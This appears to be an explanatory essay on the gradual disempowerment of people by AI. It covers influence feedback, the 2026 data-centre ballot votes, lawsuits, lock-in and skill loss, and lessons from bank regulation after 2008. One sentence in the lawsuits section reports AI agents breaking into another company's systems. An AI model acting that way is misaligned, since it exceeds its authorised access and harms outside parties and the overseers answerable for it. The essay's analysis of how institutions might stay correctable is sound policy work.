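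A simple formula shows what Kulveit and Jedlička disagree about. Suppose companies gain $G$ points of influence. In each later round, every point they have just gained brings them another $g$ points, while opposition takes back $r$. As long as $g - r$ is between 0 and 1, the total gain is

$$\frac{G}{1 - (g - r)}$$

If $g$ is 0.8 and nobody resists, an initial gain of 10 points grows to 50. If opposition raises $r$ to 0.5, it grows to only about 14. But if $g - r$ reaches 1, the gains continue until there is no influence left to win. Neither paper uses this formula, and nobody has measured $g$ or $r$ for AI. The formula suggests that resistance could make a large difference even if it falls well short of stopping the gains, and that the existence of resistance shows little about whether society can still correct these institutions.

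Other pressures would help the companies even if they never lobbied anyone. Employers have to pay human workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, while AI has few equivalent costs. Labour laws meant to protect workers could therefore give firms another reason to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and students to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. If young people avoid training as accountants because they expect AI to do the work by 2035, there may be too few accountants to take the work back from AI.

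Governments may also protect institutions that they have come to depend on. Texas exempts data centres, which house the computers that run AI, from its sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the research group Good Jobs First projects this will cost the state nearly $3.3 billion. The tax break mainly shows that the state wanted to attract the industry. Once data centres pay a large share of a county's property tax, local officials will have a stronger reason to keep them. National governments could also come to depend on AI companies for defence. For example, the National Security Agency reportedly began using a new Anthropic model during the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

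### What voters and courts changed in 2026

On 3 November 2026, American voters had an unusual chance to act directly against the AI industry. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states. The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026).

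Some of these votes changed what companies can do. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists bans, limits on electricity use and zoning votes on particular sites, all of which can stop a project. It also lists advisory questions, which only express an opinion. Developers can look elsewhere among the nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States, though far fewer have enough spare electricity. Many of the votes probably took place because opponents had already organised, so 40 out of 41 is a poor guide to how the whole country would vote.

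The votes also had little to do with who makes decisions. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger about utility bills and pollution, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds concern about local control. Rejecting a local data centre won't change the loans made by a bank whose credit model runs 500 miles away. If enough places refused data centres, computing power would become scarcer and every AI company would have to slow down. That would be a crude form of correction, but people could use it without understanding any AI system.

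The midterm elections on the same day have not yet led to laws that change how any institution uses AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins but don't take control until January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Congressional committees can demand documents without the president's agreement, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local contests. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, which is some evidence against a simple version of mutual reinforcement, in which money reliably buys political influence.

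Ruddock reports that during their campaigns in Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico called for an end to the sales tax exemption, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged her opponent to halt data centre projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Talarico will have no vote on the exemption, because it is a state tax and he will serve in the US Senate.

Opinion polls can show public opposition, but they don't force institutions to change. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of US adults held that view, and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Politicians have reason to notice majorities this large, but someone can be very concerned about AI and still choose a candidate because of rent or healthcare.

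The lawsuits could eventually do more. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's agents broke into another company's systems. The state argues that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate and the attack was foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. In early December, there was no sign yet that either case had changed a company's conduct. Like the regulation and liability that ended earlier safety races, California's case concerns a particular harm with a known cause. The nonprofits are asking for much more, and they rely partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders about future danger.

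Courts could also make restraint harder. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies in September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. If the subscribers won, a company that wanted to slow down would have more reason to fear coordinating with its rivals.

The clearest changes in AI companies' behavior in 2026 were decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic themselves to delay a release and a training run. Public pressure may have contributed, but both companies gave safety or security as the reason. Outsiders have shown that they can obstruct the industry's buildings, but not yet that they can change how it develops or uses AI.

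### Does wide adoption make AI harder to remove?

People can get stuck with a technology even when a better one exists, which economists call lock-in. Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which used more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War. Once one width became standard, changing it would have meant replacing track and trains across the country. Sunk costs and habits can also lock in a choice.

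For now, customers can change AI suppliers easily. *Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) notes that the leading models behave similarly and that software can send a request to whichever supplier a customer prefers. *Contested Ground* (2025), a study of competition in generative AI, finds that business customers use several suppliers, probably because they fear getting stuck with one.

AI companies have a strong reason to change this. If customers see models as interchangeable, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running them, and the companies may never recover what they spent on data centres. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to sell products that are harder to leave. The most extreme version is a "digital worker" that joins every team in a company and learns how the whole organisation works. They see Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first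 such product from a major AI company. A company that stopped using its digital worker could lose what the product had learned about every office, not just one, as when a secretary resigns.

History is somewhat reassuring here. Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that required huge investment, including railways, electricity and telecoms, and found that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept most of the value it created, because competition or regulation reduced their profits. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes this mostly to regulation in those three industries. If he is right, governments did bring powerful infrastructure companies under control. But low profits don't make a company easy to do without, since even an electricity supplier that earns very little can shut down a city.

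Using several suppliers doesn't ensure that an institution can stop using AI. A hospital that schedules operations with three competing AI systems can bargain over the price, but it can't stop using AI if it no longer employs anyone who can schedule operations. If another hospital still has human schedulers, it can lend staff, train new ones and show patients how scheduling works without AI. This help isn't available if every hospital has made the same change. Wide adoption can therefore make a pivotal institution's choices harder to reverse even if nothing changes inside the institution.

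Wide use also gives more people the means to object. People who use AI every day learn what it gets wrong, so they may be less likely to believe an official who says the system can't be mistaken. Narayanan points out that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, so a tenant or small business could challenge a decision they once had to accept. Broad access also makes it harder for a few officials or executives to have far better AI than everyone else. But people who rely on AI for income or companionship may defend it, and institutions can use AI to answer lawsuits too.

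Which effect is stronger probably depends on how deeply people use AI. The table sets out the likely results, which are inferences from these arguments.

| | Shallow use | Deep use |
|---|---|---|
| **A few institutions** | Easy to reverse, because staff still do the work | Reversible if outsiders have legal power and people elsewhere still have the skills |
| **Most of the economy** | Usually reversible, and many people understand AI well enough to challenge it | Hardest to reverse, because few people or rival institutions could take over |

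People can also slide from shallow into deep use without noticing. In the ICML talk, Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which someone uses AI for tasks they have not mastered and loses what little skill they had. A country with wide but shallow use might have the best chance of correcting its institutions, but its people would have to keep practising the skills they wanted to preserve. Armies are an exception to much of this, because a country has no second army to take over from one that can no longer operate without AI.

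### What happened to the banks after 2008

By 2008, a few banks had become so important that governments felt unable to let them fail. That October, the US Congress authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which put large banks under stricter supervision. The same year, the Basel Committee raised international requirements for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The figures below, from the Federal Reserve, JPMorgan's accounts and the two US laws, show how much changed.

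| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the largest US banks, relative to their risk | 5.5% (2009) | More than 12% (2016) |
| Assets of JPMorgan, the largest US bank | $2.2 trillion (2008) | $4.0 trillion (2024) |
| JPMorgan's assets compared with US GDP | About 15% (2008) | About 14% (2024) |
| Assets at which stricter supervision became automatic | $50 billion (2010) | $250 billion (2018) |

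Regulators changed how the banks behaved. They made the banks hold far more capital and write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down the economy. In April 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five large US banks. When Wells Fargo still had not fixed its plan that December, regulators barred it from buying certain kinds of business until it did. Regulators could similarly ask a pivotal institution to plan how it would return to human operation, and test that plan with a drill.

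They did much less about the concentration of power. JPMorgan was about as large relative to the economy in 2024 as in 2008. Some of the new rules were also weakened within a decade. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter supervision, after years of lobbying by banks below the new limit. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, had $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that weaker rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. The government then protected all of the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit. Two months later, regulators sold another failed bank, First Republic, to JPMorgan, the country's largest bank. US law normally bars a bank with more than 10% of the country's deposits from buying another bank, but it makes an exception when the bank being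 bought is failing.

AI would probably be harder to correct than the banks were after 2008. Millions of Americans lost their jobs and homes in the financial crisis, so legislators could hardly ignore it, whereas gradual disempowerment might never produce a crash. Regulators after 2008 also knew how banks worked and could hire people who had run them. An agency that tried to take decisions back from AI might find few people who still knew how to make them, and it might be using one of the AI companies' models to write the rules.
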